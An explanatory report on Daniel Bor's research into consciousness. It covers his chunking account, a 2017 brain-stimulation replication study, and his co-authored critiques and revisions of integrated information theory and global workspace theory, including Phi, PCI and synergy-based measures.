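# Daniel Bor on integrated information theory and global workspace theory

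## Bor's own account of consciousness and the theories he compares

Daniel Bor is a cognitive neuroscientist at Queen Mary University of London who studies how brains produce consciousness. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as seeing a colour or feeling pain, which disappears under a general anaesthetic. Two theories recur in his writing. Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a certain kind of information that a system holds as a whole and its parts do not. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely.

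Bor came to these theories from the study of memory. According to his Queen Mary University of London staff page, *Dr Daniel Bor*, he finished a degree in philosophy and psychology at Oxford in 1997 and moved to Cambridge for a doctorate with Adrian Owen and John Duncan. He joined the University of Sussex's consciousness centre in 2010, returned to Cambridge in 2017 on a Wellcome Trust fellowship, and moved to Queen Mary in 2021. His early experiments studied working memory, the small store that holds a telephone number while one dials it, and chunking, the grouping of separate items into one meaningful unit. His laboratory now applies information theory, the mathematics of how much can be learned about one variable from another, to both dementia and consciousness.

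### Integrated information and the global workspace

Tononi begins with experience and works back to the physical world. He takes a few properties to be true of every conceivable experience and calls them axioms. In the 2023 version of the theory, the starting point is that experience exists. Every experience is also intrinsic (it exists for its subject), specific (it is this experience and no other), unitary (nobody sees the left half of a scene separately from the right), definite (it has these contents and borders, no more and no less) and structured (its contents stand in relations to one another). For each axiom, Tononi writes a postulate, a condition that a physical system must meet to support an experience with that property. Because experience is intrinsic, the system's units must act on one another. Because experience is unitary, any division of the system into parts must disrupt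 its causal workings.

Phi (Φ) measures how far a system meets this demand for unity. The 2008 version of the measure, the one Bor discussed in 2012, is simple enough to work out by hand. It compares what the present state of the whole system reveals about its past with what the parts reveal separately. For a system in two parts:

Φ = D[ p(past | present) ‖ p(past₁ | present₁) × p(past₂ | present₂) ]

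D is the relative entropy, which measures in bits how far the first probability distribution departs from the second, and the cut between the parts is chosen to lose the least information. If two units, each on or off, copy each other at every step, the pair's present state identifies one past state out of four, which is worth 2 bits. Either unit alone gives no information about its own past, because it has just copied the other, so Φ is 2 bits. If each unit copies itself instead, the pair's present state still identifies its past state exactly, but Φ is zero because each unit's present state already identifies its own past.

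Tononi also claims that an experience is identical to the causal structure of a set of units that has more Φ than any other set overlapping it, and that the value of Φ is the quantity of consciousness. Neurons have no special status in this account. In *What Is the Fundamental Nature of Consciousness?*, which was for general readers, Tononi treated Φ as the degree to which any being, human or mule, is conscious.

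Baars started from a different puzzle, which was why conscious thought is narrow and serial when the brain does so much at once without awareness. He proposed that unconscious specialist processes compete for a limited workspace, and that the winner's content then goes out to all the others. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues proposed where this workspace is in the brain. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) place it in neurons with long-range connections, which are densest in prefrontal, parieto-temporal and cingulate cortex. On their model, a stimulus either fails to enter the workspace or sets off an "ignition", a sudden, self-sustaining burst of activity across the frontal and parietal lobes. Experimenters can look for this ignition through late amplification of the sensory signal and synchrony between distant regions.

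Mudrik (2025) recounts a public debate in 2022 at which Dehaene defended global workspace theory and Melanie Boly defended IIT. Two other speakers defended competing theories. Stephen Fleming argued for higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious when the person is aware of being in it. Victor Lamme argued for recurrent processing theory, on which a perception becomes conscious when later sensory areas feed signals back to earlier ones.

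### Consciousness as a search for patterns

Bor published his own account in a popular book, *The Ravenous Brain* (2012). This report draws on reviewers and the publisher for the book's argument, and takes Bor's own words from an article he wrote with the Sussex neuroscientist Anil Seth in the same year. According to the publisher, Hachette Book Group, the book describes consciousness as an "idea factory" that evolved to gather knowledge faster. Sanders, in *BOOK REVIEW*, quotes Bor's phrase "chronic mental hunger", which refers to a hunger for structure. In an example from Scientific American's *MIND Reviews*, ABC CIA IRS TSA is far easier to memorise than CSB ICR AAI CTA because the reader can chunk the letters into familiar acronyms. Bor puts this chunking at the root of conscious thought.

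Bor and Seth (2012), in *Consciousness and the prefrontal parietal network*, tie the idea to a set of frontal and parietal regions that are active in attention and working memory. They cite brain scans in which this network becomes active when an ambiguous picture seems to change, and others in which its frontal part becomes less active as an anaesthetic takes effect. They also describe a patient with neglect, a loss of awareness on one side of space after brain damage. When something on the right competed for attention, the patient missed half the touches on a left finger. The intact parts of the network responded only to the touches the patient felt.

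In their account, most behaviour is automatic, and consciousness is for dealing with cases where a routine fails, usually because the situation is new or complicated. The relevant signals then enter consciousness, where attention selects among them and working memory holds them together. Chunking finds a regularity in them, which compresses the data and may reveal how some part of the world works. With practice the solution becomes automatic, freeing consciousness for the next problem. This fits the common finding that practice lowers both activity in the network and awareness of a task's details.

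Bor's account depends on attention being necessary for consciousness, which a growing number of researchers denied in 2012. Christof Koch, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and others held that attention and consciousness could each occur without the other. Bor and Seth accept that people can attend to things they don't see, since attention to a spot increases the effect of an invisible shape there. But they dispute that people can see things without attending to them. When volunteers had to track several moving objects, 88 per cent failed at first to notice a natural scene, compared with 4 per cent when there was only the scene to deal with. An experiment on after-images is harder for Bor and Seth to explain. Seeing the original image made the after-image last longer, but attending to the original shortened it. They suggest that attention might suppress a useless after-image so that something more important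 can reach awareness. This is possible, but they offer no independent evidence for it. Nobody knows how to remove all attention from a waking person, so it is hard to test whether attention is necessary.

### The chunking experiments

Bor's case for chunking began with a memory task on a four-by-four grid. Volunteers watched a dot move from square to square and then had to remember its path. Some paths formed recognisable shapes, such as letters, and others did not. Pang, Tang and colleagues (2019) summarise the results in *Resolving the Electroencephalographic Correlates of Rapid Goal-Directed Chunking in the Frontal-Parietal Network*. They report that the structured paths produced more activity in prefrontal cortex and the inferior parietal lobule while people took them in, and that the shapeless paths produced more in parietal and premotor areas during the delay. Structure makes the task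 easier, so if prefrontal cortex were simply more active on harder problems, the shapeless paths should have activated it more.

Bor and Owen then compared five tasks in the scanner: remembering random digits, remembering digits that repeated a memorized sequence, remembering digits that followed a mathematical rule, retrieving facts from long-term memory, and mental arithmetic. The two tasks with structured digits activated the prefrontal parietal network more than the other three, and digits that followed the mathematical rule activated it most. Judging by accuracy scores, the other three tasks were at least as hard as these two.

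Later work by other groups supports Bor's theory only in part. The theory concerns actively searching for a pattern, not instantly recognising one that practice has made familiar, and chess can be used to test the difference. Bartlett, Boggan and Krawczyk (2013), in *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess*, scanned eleven masters, three of them grandmasters, and eleven weaker players while they watched for repeated images of chessboards. With normal positions the masters scored 98 per cent and the weaker players 84. With randomly placed pieces the gap was much smaller, at 89 and 86. The random boards drew more activity from the masters' left parietal and left frontal regions, as Bor's theory predicts for people searching for order when the patterns they know don't apply. But the masters reported fewer groupings on those boards (1.8 on average, against 2.9 on normal ones), so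 the activity seems to be related more to searching for patterns than to finding them. Bartlett and colleagues also claim the effect only for "at least one component" of the network.

Pang and colleagues raise a different problem. They recorded brain waves from 18 students who combined parts of Chinese characters into whole ones. When the parts were meaningful units, fast gamma-band activity rose first over parietal and occipital cortex, at about 350 to 420 milliseconds, and activity over the frontal lobes rose only afterwards. They suggest that the back of the brain does the chunking and the front evaluates the result. Their comparison task was much harder (84 per cent correct against 99), so difficulty may explain some of the contrast.

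None of these experiments compares a conscious chunk with an unconscious one. Bor and Seth suggest that chunking may be central to awareness because it strongly activates the same network that is active in studies of awareness. They present this as a possibility, and overlap between brain regions can support little more than that.

### Between Tononi and Dehaene

In his review of *The Ravenous Brain* for Times Higher Education, Bekinschtein (2012) reports that Bor presents Lamme's, Dehaene's and Tononi's theories of consciousness. Bekinschtein, who had known Bor at Cambridge, writes, "I suspect Bor leans in some ways towards Tononi", but also finds him "very much in line with" Dehaene's work.

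The article with Seth supports the second half of this better than the first. Bor and Seth call Baars's theory the predominant cognitive theory of consciousness and credit it with explaining why experience is unified and serial. They find Dehaene's theory the most explicit of the neural theories about the prefrontal parietal network. But they object that the neural version has lost psychological detail that Baars had included, especially the role of working memory, and that nobody has specified "broadcast" well in neural terms. Bor's chunking theory is most naturally read as an attempt to restore that psychological detail. It adds a purpose to the workspace and keeps its architecture.

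They are less enthusiastic about Tononi's theory. They explain integrated information carefully, and their conclusion borrows the term to describe chunking as a way of reshaping it. But they note that IIT gives their network no specific role and that for Tononi any system with enough integrated information would be conscious. They also describe a weaker reading, which Seth had helped to develop, in which integrated information is an explanatory correlate, meaning a neural process that accompanies a feature of consciousness and helps explain its character. On that reading, high Φ may be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and the prefrontal parietal network could be a further requirement. Bor and his co-authors would later call the full theory strong IIT and the more modest programme weak IIT. The best available evidence on whether Bor alone was warmer towards Tononi in the book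 is Bekinschtein's use of the word "suspect".

Bor devotes a chapter to other minds, "Being bird-brained is not an insult: uncovering alien consciousness", but no reviewer mentions him applying Φ or the workspace to an animal or a machine in it. The New York Journal of Books reviewer reports that in *The Ravenous Brain* Bor likes to compare consciousness to the information processing of computers. This comparison does not amount to a claim that a computer could be conscious, and on the weaker reading of IIT, a high Φ would not by itself make a computer conscious.

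### The 2017 stimulation study

Brain scans show which regions are active during an experience, but not which ones the experience depends on. In the journal collection that carried Bor and Seth's article, Catherine Tallon-Baudry also objected that some of the network's activity might reflect the act of reporting an experience. Transcranial magnetic stimulation can help identify causes, because a coil held against the scalp briefly disturbs the cortex beneath it. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues used it on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a frontal part of Bor's network. Their volunteers could still tell two shapes apart as well as before, but how clearly they reported seeing the shapes became a less reliable guide to whether they were right. This was a loss of metacognition, knowledge of one's own knowledge, which many researchers take as an index of awareness.

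Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex...*, tried to reproduce the result of Rounis and colleagues and extend it to parietal cortex. Ninety volunteers each saw a square and a diamond for 33 milliseconds, followed by a mask. They said which shape was on which side, and whether they were guessing or had some confidence. Software adjusted the contrast to keep everyone near 75 per cent correct. After 300 trials, each volunteer received two 20-second trains of magnetic pulses and then did 300 more trials. Four groups received the pulses over different combinations of frontal and parietal sites. A control group received them over the top of the head, whereas Rounis and colleagues had used sham stimulation.

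The main measure, meta-d′ − d′, comes from signal detection theory. A person's sensitivity to the shapes is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z is the inverse of the normal distribution. Meta-d′ is the sensitivity one would infer from the confidence ratings, so the difference measures how well confidence tracks performance. Rounis and colleagues had found that this difference fell by 0.4 relative to sham. Bor and colleagues found a rise of 0.06 relative to the control site (p = 0.41), and no significant effect for any other group or measure.

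In a second experiment, 27 people received stimulation at the frontal site, and those whose score changed by at least 0.4 were called back. Of the 17 with usable data, three got worse and four got better. Six of those seven also changed markedly after stimulation of the control site, and the seventh had improved after frontal stimulation, so no one showed the pattern that Rounis and colleagues described.

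Much depends on which data count as usable. The function z goes to plus or minus infinity as a rate approaches 1 or 0, so raising a hit rate from 0.50 to 0.55 shifts d′ by 0.13, but raising it from 0.94 to 0.99 shifts d′ by 0.77. Bor and colleagues therefore excluded anyone with a rate below 0.05 or above 0.95. Together with other exclusions, this cut their first experiment from 90 people to 53. The same rule would have left Rounis and colleagues with 7 of their 20. When Bor and colleagues put their own extreme cases back, they found a significant frontal effect (p = 0.037, one-tailed), but it came more from an unexplained improvement in the control group than from a decline in the frontal group.

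Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters replied in 2018; Brian Maniscalco had worked on the original study. As Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) report in *Response to Ruby et al*, the three argued that simulations showed the exclusions did not reduce false positives, and that the full data had replicated the 2010 finding. Bor and colleagues answered that a measure should be excluded once it has broken down, whatever the effect on error rates. They added that the supposed replication disappeared under a test suited to such irregular data (p = 0.19) and under another standard method of estimating meta-d′ (p = 0.66).

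Bor and his colleagues have the stronger argument about the replication, but their null result is weaker than the 2017 article suggests. A Bayes factor below one third conventionally counts as substantial evidence for no effect. Only three of the twelve comparisons in the first experiment met that threshold, and the pooled frontal data narrowly missed it at 0.34. By the critics' own calculation, which the 2018 reply quotes, none of the experiments on either side had much more than a 40 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Later work has not settled the matter. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported...*, a 2020 study that used scans to aim the coil, concluded that metacognition does depend on the lateral prefrontal cortex. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022), in *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, still described the stimulation evidence as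 inconsistent when they registered a plan for a new test.

This failure matters most for higher-order theories, because some of their defenders place awareness of one's own mental states in exactly this part of prefrontal cortex. The experiment tests global workspace theory less directly, because a workspace spread over many regions might still function when one is weakened. Bor and colleagues themselves suggest that parietal cortex could take over, or that pulses at medically safe strength are too weak to have an effect. The failure doesn't support IIT, since the experiment tested no prediction about integrated information.

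Other laboratories produced evidence that was awkward for Bor's own theory. When researchers inferred what people saw from their eye movements instead of asking them to report it, activity in the prefrontal parietal network fell sharply. In 2012, Bor and Seth had written of "compelling evidence" that core correlates of consciousness lie in that network. In 2017, they and two co-authors called the network's critical role a "previously dominant assumption" and judged their results consistent with the challenge to it. In their 2018 reply, the same four denied having ruled out prefrontal cortex and called its role in awareness an open question.

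## What Bor and his co-authors accept and reject in integrated information theory

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, cite Bor's *The Ravenous Brain* as an example of the criticism that Φ is impractical to apply to real brain data, which leaves IIT without testable predictions. Ten years after the book, Bor was the third of five authors on *The strength of weak integrated information theory* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2022), which tried to separate the usable part of the theory from the rest. The paper cites a survey in which researchers favoured measures of neural integration as indicators of consciousness but thought IIT less promising than its competitors. It suggests that these views are compatible because IIT has two distinct parts.

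### Strong and weak versions

Strong IIT, Tononi's full theory, applies its identity claim to any physical system, and its proponents hope it will solve the "hard problem" of why physical processes come with experience. Weak IIT is a research programme that aims only to explain, predict and control particular features of experience, which Seth calls the "real problem". It treats integrated information as an explanatory correlate of consciousness and leaves open whether a conscious system must have it. So far it applies only to nervous systems, and Mediano and colleagues make no claim for it beyond the brain. Strong theorists want the fundamentally correct measure of integrated information even if nobody can compute it, while weak theorists want one that works on recordings.

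Weak IIT keeps two of Tononi's observations about experience. The first is that experience is unified. Different brain regions encode the colours, sounds and memories of a single moment, so if those regions jointly produce one experience, they should do it by interacting, and their activity should be statistically interdependent. The second is that each experience rules out a great many others. A brain with a rich conscious life should therefore pass through many different states, which it could not do if activity in all its regions always changed together. So conscious brain activity should be both varied and interdependent. Weak IIT predicts that the brain actually enters these many states, whereas strong IIT requires only that they be possible.

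This makes it plausible that consciousness in brains involves such activity. It gives no reason to think that such activity is enough for consciousness, and Mediano and colleagues don't claim that it is. It also doesn't determine which statistic to use, which causes much of the later trouble.

### Why Φ may have no value for a brain

To calculate Φ, one imagines putting a system into every possible state with equal probability, and asks what its state one step later reveals about where it started. Barrett and Mediano write the starting point as:

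P(X₀, X₁) = P(X₁ | X₀) × Pᵤ(X₀)

X₀ is the earlier state, X₁ is the later one, and Pᵤ gives every earlier state the same probability. The remaining term, P(X₁ | X₀), is the probability of each later state given the earlier one. The system's own workings fix this term only if the system has no memory, meaning that the probability of X₁ depends only on X₀.

If a unit always repeats its state from two steps ago and is on now, its next state depends on its previous one. If it has been on all along, it will stay on. If it has been alternating between on and off, it will turn off. If its previous state was set by a coin toss, it is equally likely to be on or off next. Someone who knows the unit's rule can therefore still calculate the probability that it will be on next as 1, 0 or ½, depending on what they assume about its past.

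Treating the unit's last two states as a single state would repair this case. But IIT requires a search over every graining of a system (every way of dividing it up in space, in time and into possible states), and uses the one with the most integrated information. Barrett and Mediano argue that if even one graining has memory, the maximum is undefined.

They considered assuming that all past histories are equally likely, and found systems for which this fails too. In their example, a number goes up or down by 1 at random at each step, and the graining records only whether it is above a threshold θ. If it is above θ now, the chance that it will still be above θ at the next step is:

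1 − ½ × P(the number is exactly θ + 1, given that it is above θ)

The number could be anywhere on an infinite line, and no probability distribution is uniform over such a line, so the formula is undefined.

Bor is the fifth of seven authors on *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, April 2026), which concludes that the theory's algorithm "does not produce an output for brains". The reason is that brains have memory at many levels, from the currents through single membrane channels to the electrical rhythms on the scalp. Bor and his co-authors also reject Kleiner and Tull's 2021 suggestion to repair the algorithm by using whole future trajectories instead of only the next state. The calculation would still have to predict one part of a system without any information about another part's present state, and memory leaves that prediction unspecified too.

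This seems to be the most serious technical objection, because it concerns whether Φ exists, not just whether anyone can find it. A defender of strong IIT could consider only grainings without memory, but would have to justify this from the axioms, and it would exclude the grainings neuroscientists typically use to model brains. Barrett and colleagues suggest a more drastic remedy, a formula that depends only on the geometry of the system's present state. They admit this would give causal mechanisms a smaller role in the theory, and they are agnostic about whether any revision will succeed.

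### Ties, scales, fields and axioms

Two candidates can also tie for the maximum, which leaves the rest of the calculation undefined. Mediano and colleagues accept that ties may be unlikely in practice, but consider them a defect in a theory presented as fundamental.

The search itself is intractable. Even for one graining, computing time grows faster than exponentially with the number of components, and a neuron can be divided into smaller and smaller parts, down to its particles. According to Barrett and colleagues, the full algorithm has run only on toy systems of on/off units that are treated as indivisible. Unlike the memory problem, this doesn't count against the truth of strong IIT, because, as Barrett and Mediano note, a physical system might have a maximum that no outside observer could compute.

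Another objection comes from physics. IIT's formulas apply only to separate units that change state in separate ticks of time. They also assume that all states are equally likely, which is impossible for a quantity such as a neuron's voltage if it varies continuously without strict limits. The most successful fundamental theories, including general relativity and the standard model of particle physics, describe continuous fields. Barrett and colleagues would like IIT to be rewritten for the electromagnetic field, with neurons giving the field its complicated shape. Barrett has argued for this since 2014, but there is still no formula. The mismatch with physics matters only because strong IIT is meant to describe something as basic as mass or charge; a theory about brains could use discrete units.

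The 2026 paper softens one criticism from 2022, when Mediano and colleagues endorsed an argument by the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch that two of the theory's axioms conflict. One says that experience is intrinsic to its subject. The other implies that a system is conscious only if no overlapping system has more integrated information, which makes its consciousness depend on things outside it. In the later paper, Bor and his co-authors reply that "intrinsic" need only mean independent of any observer's point of view. Matter outside a system could then affect whether it is conscious without contradiction. Bor and his four 2022 co-authors all signed the later paper, so the reply comes close to withdrawing their own criticism.

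### The perturbational complexity index

The best evidence that supporters cite for IIT comes from the perturbational complexity index (PCI), a measure that works on real patients. Casali (2013) and a team that included Tononi introduced it in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. A magnetic pulse disturbs the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the response over the next 300 milliseconds. Software estimates which patches of cortex the signals came from and marks each patch, at each moment, as significantly active (1) or not (0). A compression algorithm, like those that shrink computer files, then measures how much irreducible pattern this grid of ones and zeros contains. PCI is the result, corrected for the overall amount of activity.

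PCI should be low if the response stays near the pulse, or if it spreads everywhere in the same form, since a repetitive grid compresses well. In one sleeper, a stronger pulse set off activity across much of the cortex, but PCI was only 0.23, compared with 0.21 for a weaker pulse and 0.51 when the same person was awake.

Scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 in 32 healthy people who were awake, and from 0.12 to 0.31 in dreamless sleep or under any of three anaesthetics. Six patients in a vegetative state, awake but with no sign of awareness, scored between 0.19 and 0.31. Two patients with locked-in syndrome, who were aware but could communicate only by moving their eyes, scored between 0.51 and 0.62.

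Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, set a cutoff for the index using 150 people who could later report whether they had been conscious. The cutoff sorted them without error. Among patients, 36 of 38 in a minimally conscious state, who show slight or intermittent signs of awareness, scored above it, as did 9 of 43 in a vegetative state. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports similar results in a separate sample, where 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive ones scored above the cutoff. The vegetative and unresponsive patients who scored above it may have a hidden capacity for consciousness, or the index may be wrong about them, and it is difficult to tell which without any report from the patients.

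### Proxies and approximations

Bor and his co-authors accept these results but deny that they are measurements of Φ. Barrett and colleagues call one quantity an approximation of another only if both are well-defined and there is a known limit on how much they can differ. Newton's theory approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket, because physicists can calculate the largest possible error. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, because it carries some information about it but no formula connects the two. If Φ has no defined value for a brain, nothing can approximate it, and PCI can only be a proxy.

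PCI also differs greatly from Φ in other ways. Measuring PCI involves a pulse at one site, while calculating Φ requires setting every element into every possible state. The axiom of definiteness requires comparisons between overlapping systems and between grainings, and PCI includes neither. Mediano and colleagues point out that a response confined to a small area could in theory score highly on PCI if it were varied enough, although this is unlikely in a real brain. The only demonstrations that link signal diversity to Φ come from small systems of logic gates.

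PCI therefore supports the idea that conscious brain activity is varied and integrated, but it doesn't favour strong IIT over weaker theories. Barrett and colleagues add that the results are arguably just as compatible with global neuronal workspace theory. They still credit Tononi's theory with the discovery, because they find it hard to imagine anyone developing PCI without some version of IIT. They also identify a test of strong IIT that doesn't require a value for Φ. The theory implies that disabling a silent neuron could change experience even though the neuron's activity stays the same, and the INTREPID consortium is trying to check this. The test will be imperfect because neurons always have some baseline activity.

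### Φ-like measures under anaesthesia

Researchers have also devised measures that more closely resemble Φ and can be calculated from ordinary brain recordings. They still compare the whole with its parts, but use the states a brain actually enters instead of assuming that all states are equally likely. If these measures track consciousness, they should fall under anaesthesia. Mediano and colleagues list several studies in which they did, and some that fit this prediction less well. Kim, Hudetz and colleagues (2018) reported in *Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography* that, under anaesthesia, one such measure fell in the alpha band of brain waves but rose in all the others.

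Later results are also mixed. Nilsen, Arena and Storm (2024), in *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information*, compared PCI with five Φ-like measures in rats. Under propofol, a version of PCI adapted for rats fell from an average of 42 to 7. The Φ-like measures all rose on average under each of three anaesthetics. Only one rise was statistically significant, but under propofol that measure more than doubled, from 0.027 to 0.063.

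*An implementation of integrated information theory in resting-state fMRI* describes an attempt to apply the third version of Tononi's own Φ to brain scans of 17 people under propofol. Φ followed the level of consciousness most closely in the frontoparietal and dorsal attention networks. This may support Bor's view, since he had already linked consciousness to frontal and parietal regions. By the standard Barrett and colleagues set, however, these Φ values are still proxies, because no one has searched through all the grainings of a brain.

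Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues obtained the most consistent result in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (2026). Mediano and Rosas were among the authors, but Bor was not. The team used a revised measure, Φ_R, which corrects a counting error in the 2008 approach. When two regions carry the same information, the older formula subtracts it twice, once for each region, which can make the total negative. Φ_R fell under anaesthesia in humans, macaques, marmosets and mice, except with one drug combination in the mice. It rose again when electrical stimulation of the central thalamus roused anaesthetised macaques.

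The correction has a mathematical justification that doesn't depend on the anaesthesia results, so Φ_R is more than a lucky choice among many measures. But Nilsen and colleagues did not test Φ_R on their rats, and they recorded electrical activity, whereas Luppi and colleagues used blood-flow scans, so neither study refutes the other. With so many measures available, a fall in one is weak evidence unless researchers chose that measure in advance.

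### What the 2026 authors credit and what they find missing

Bor and his 2026 co-authors give IIT the most credit for its accounts of how space and time feel, which don't require a value for Φ. In a flat grid of units, each connected to its neighbours, dividing any connected patch cuts at least one link and so loses information about what happens next. A set of units with a gap in it can be divided at the gap without losing any information. Only connected patches therefore count as wholes, and they overlap one another in the same pattern as the spots a person can pick out in the visual field. Haun and Tononi proposed in 2019 that this is why space feels extended. A later paper by Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi explains the flow of time in a similar way, using a chain of units whose links all point in one direction.

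Barrett and colleagues write that no other major theory has developed accounts of these features. IIT's accounts are a real but limited achievement, because a match between two patterns of overlap shows only that a grid has the right structure for spatial experience. Concluding that the grid has that experience requires strong IIT's identity claim.

They also think IIT leaves out important things. It does not yet account for metacognition (which Bor tried to disrupt with magnetic pulses in 2017), the sense of self, or the capacity for suffering. They doubt that quantities drawn from its mathematics could capture all of these, which counts against the claim that the theory is comprehensive.

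Besides the changes to the formula, Bor and his co-authors recommend that researchers label proxies as such and replace the single number Φ with several quantities. These might be Φ's average over time, how much the contents of experience vary, and how complex their structure is. They also defend IIT against objections about panpsychism and inactive grids of logic gates.

### Is weak IIT a separate theory?

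Michel and Lau (2020), in *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory*, had already made a similar distinction, using labels from a 2019 paper by Mediano, Seth and Barrett. Empirical IIT treats integrated information as a marker of consciousness, while Fundamental IIT treats it as identical to consciousness, as water is to H₂O. They warn that finding a successful marker is not evidence that the two are identical. People who are awake differ from people under anaesthesia in thought and memory as well as in experience, so the measures might be tracking cognition rather than experience.

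This doesn't matter for a marker, since a doctor can use any reliable sign, but Bor and his co-authors also want their correlate to explain experience. Michel and Lau aimed their objection at strong IIT, but it applies to weak IIT too. In the one sleeper whom Casali's team could test while dreaming, PCI was 0.46, within the waking range, so a high score doesn't require outward behaviour. But dreamers also think and remember, so this result doesn't remove the difficulty.

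Leung and Tsuchiya (2023), in *Separating weak integrated information theory into inspired and aspirational approaches*, make the opposite complaint, that weak IIT is too weak. They ask why it should keep information and integration but drop the other axioms. They argue that without the requirement that information exist for the system itself, "information" again means a coded message that someone has to read. They would split the programme in two. "Aspirational-IIT" would stay as close to Tononi's mathematics as practical limits allow, so that experiments could count for or against his theory. "IIT-inspired" research, where they put PCI, would borrow the general ideas and develop independently.

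Leung and Tsuchiya's criticism is fair, but their alternative depends on the formula that Bor and his co-authors say is broken. A simplified version of Φ can test strong IIT only if Φ itself is a definite quantity. Leung and Tsuchiya also do not answer the objection about memory.

Weak IIT is currently better described as a research programme than as a distinct theory. Its two main ideas predate IIT, as Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998 that the neural basis of consciousness is both integrated and differentiated. Mediano and colleagues say that other frameworks have already absorbed these principles. The programme is also hard to refute. Psychedelic drugs make brain signals more varied while weakening the connections between regions, and Mediano and colleagues respond by measuring the two properties separately. This is sensible, but it leaves few results that could count against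 the programme as a whole. The programme would be undermined if people reliably reported rich experiences while their brain activity was uniform or the parts of their brains did not interact.

The label "weak IIT" has still proved useful. *When Wholes Resist Decomposition*, for example, introduces a new measure of irreducibility and places it closer to weak IIT than to Tononi's theory. Weak IIT is also loose enough that Bor can accept it without giving up global workspace theory. Michel and Lau observe that global workspace theory can explain the same evidence if a workspace broadcasts best through a highly complex network.

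## Joining the global workspace to integrated information

In *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (2024), Luppi, Mediano and twelve colleagues, including Bor, used a measure adapted from IIT to look for a global workspace in the brain. They argue that the two theories "are actually addressing different aspects of consciousness" and that one architecture can accommodate both.

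The argument depends on what integration means in each theory. In global workspace theory, integration is a necessary step before broadcast. In IIT, integration is consciousness itself, and the theory doesn't specify which parts of a brain should do it. On this reading, the theories are complementary, since workspace theory lacks a measure of integration and IIT lacks an architecture.

### Synergy and redundancy

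To make "integration" precise, Bor and his co-authors use partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010. It splits the information that two sources give about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic information. A person's two eyes provide all three. Most of a scene is visible to both eyes, so that information is redundant, and closing one eye doesn't lose it. Each eye also sees a strip at the edge of the visual field that the other can't see, and that information is unique. Stereoscopic depth is synergistic information because it comes from comparing the two images and is lost when either eye closes.

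For sources X and Y and a target Z:

I(X, Y; Z) = redundancy + unique to X + unique to Y + synergy

I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose X and Y are fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and Z is their exclusive-or, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If only X is known, Z is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because Y could be either value. So X alone gives 0 bits about Z, and so does Y alone. Together they determine Z, which gives 1 bit. Any redundant or unique information would have shown up in X or Y alone, so the whole bit is synergy.

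In a brain recording, the sources are the past states of two regions and the targets are their future states. The regions can hold information redundantly, uniquely in the first, uniquely in the second, or synergistically. Each of these four ways in the past can be paired with any of the four in the future, which gives 16 possible routes. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025) call this method integrated information decomposition (ΦID) in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*. Bor was the fifth of the paper's seven authors. They sort the 16 routes into storage, copying, transfer, erasure of duplicates, and "downward" and "upward causation", in which information moves between the pair as a whole and its members. They caution that results from passive recordings concern prediction, not what an intervention would cause.

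### Repairing "whole minus sum"

ΦID explains a fault in the version of Φ that researchers often apply to recordings:

Φ = I(past of whole; future of whole) − I(past of part 1; future of part 1) − I(past of part 2; future of part 2)

If two units always hold the same unchanging bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the pair's past predicts its future perfectly, giving 1 bit of information. But each unit also predicts its own future perfectly, so the parts sum to 2 bits and Φ is 1 − 2 = −1. A negative amount of integration is hard to interpret. Tononi's 2008 formula avoids this because it assumes that all states are equally likely, which makes the parts' past states independent, but the parts of a real system are usually correlated.

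ΦID identifies the bit, which the formula has subtracted twice, as redundant in both the past and the future. Φ_R adds it back once:

Φ_R = Φ + redundancy = −1 + 1 = 0

Here the redundancy is the smallest amount of information that either unit's past gives about either unit's future. All four of these amounts are 1 bit. Zero is a sensible answer because the pair predicts nothing that one unit could not predict alone. The correction also matters in more realistic systems. In a computer model of the whole brain, Mediano and colleagues found that the uncorrected measure fell well below zero, while Φ_R peaked, at about the level of coupling that best fits scans of awake people.

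Φ_R still combines nine of the 16 routes, of which seven involve synergy and two transfer information from one unit to the other. Mediano and colleagues use three systems to show how combining routes can hide differences between systems. In the first system, the second unit copies the first. In the second, the first unit becomes the exclusive-or of both. In the third, both units change at random, except that a matching pair stays matching and a mismatched pair stays mismatched. The uncorrected Φ is 1 bit for all three, though the first system only transfers information and the third holds it entirely in the relation between its units.

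Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, including Bor, had already concluded in *What it is like to be a bit* (2021) that two brains that reach the same Φ_R by different routes might be conscious in different ways. Hydrogen and oxygen make water in one proportion and hydrogen peroxide in another, and the authors hoped for a similar chemistry of consciousness. They took no position on whether consciousness is identical to integrated information.

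Their most specific suggestion is that being a self depends on synergy that persists over time. Some people who take LSD report losing their sense of self while remaining vividly conscious, so the drug might reduce persistent synergy but not Φ_R, which brain recordings could test. But they also allow that persistent synergy might stay the same while the person misperceives it, so neither result would count against the framework. They are similarly flexible about the measure, since anyone who doubts that mere transfer could make a system conscious may remove transfer from Φ_R. This makes disagreements about odd cases more exact, but it also lets a theorist remove a counterexample by redefining the measure.

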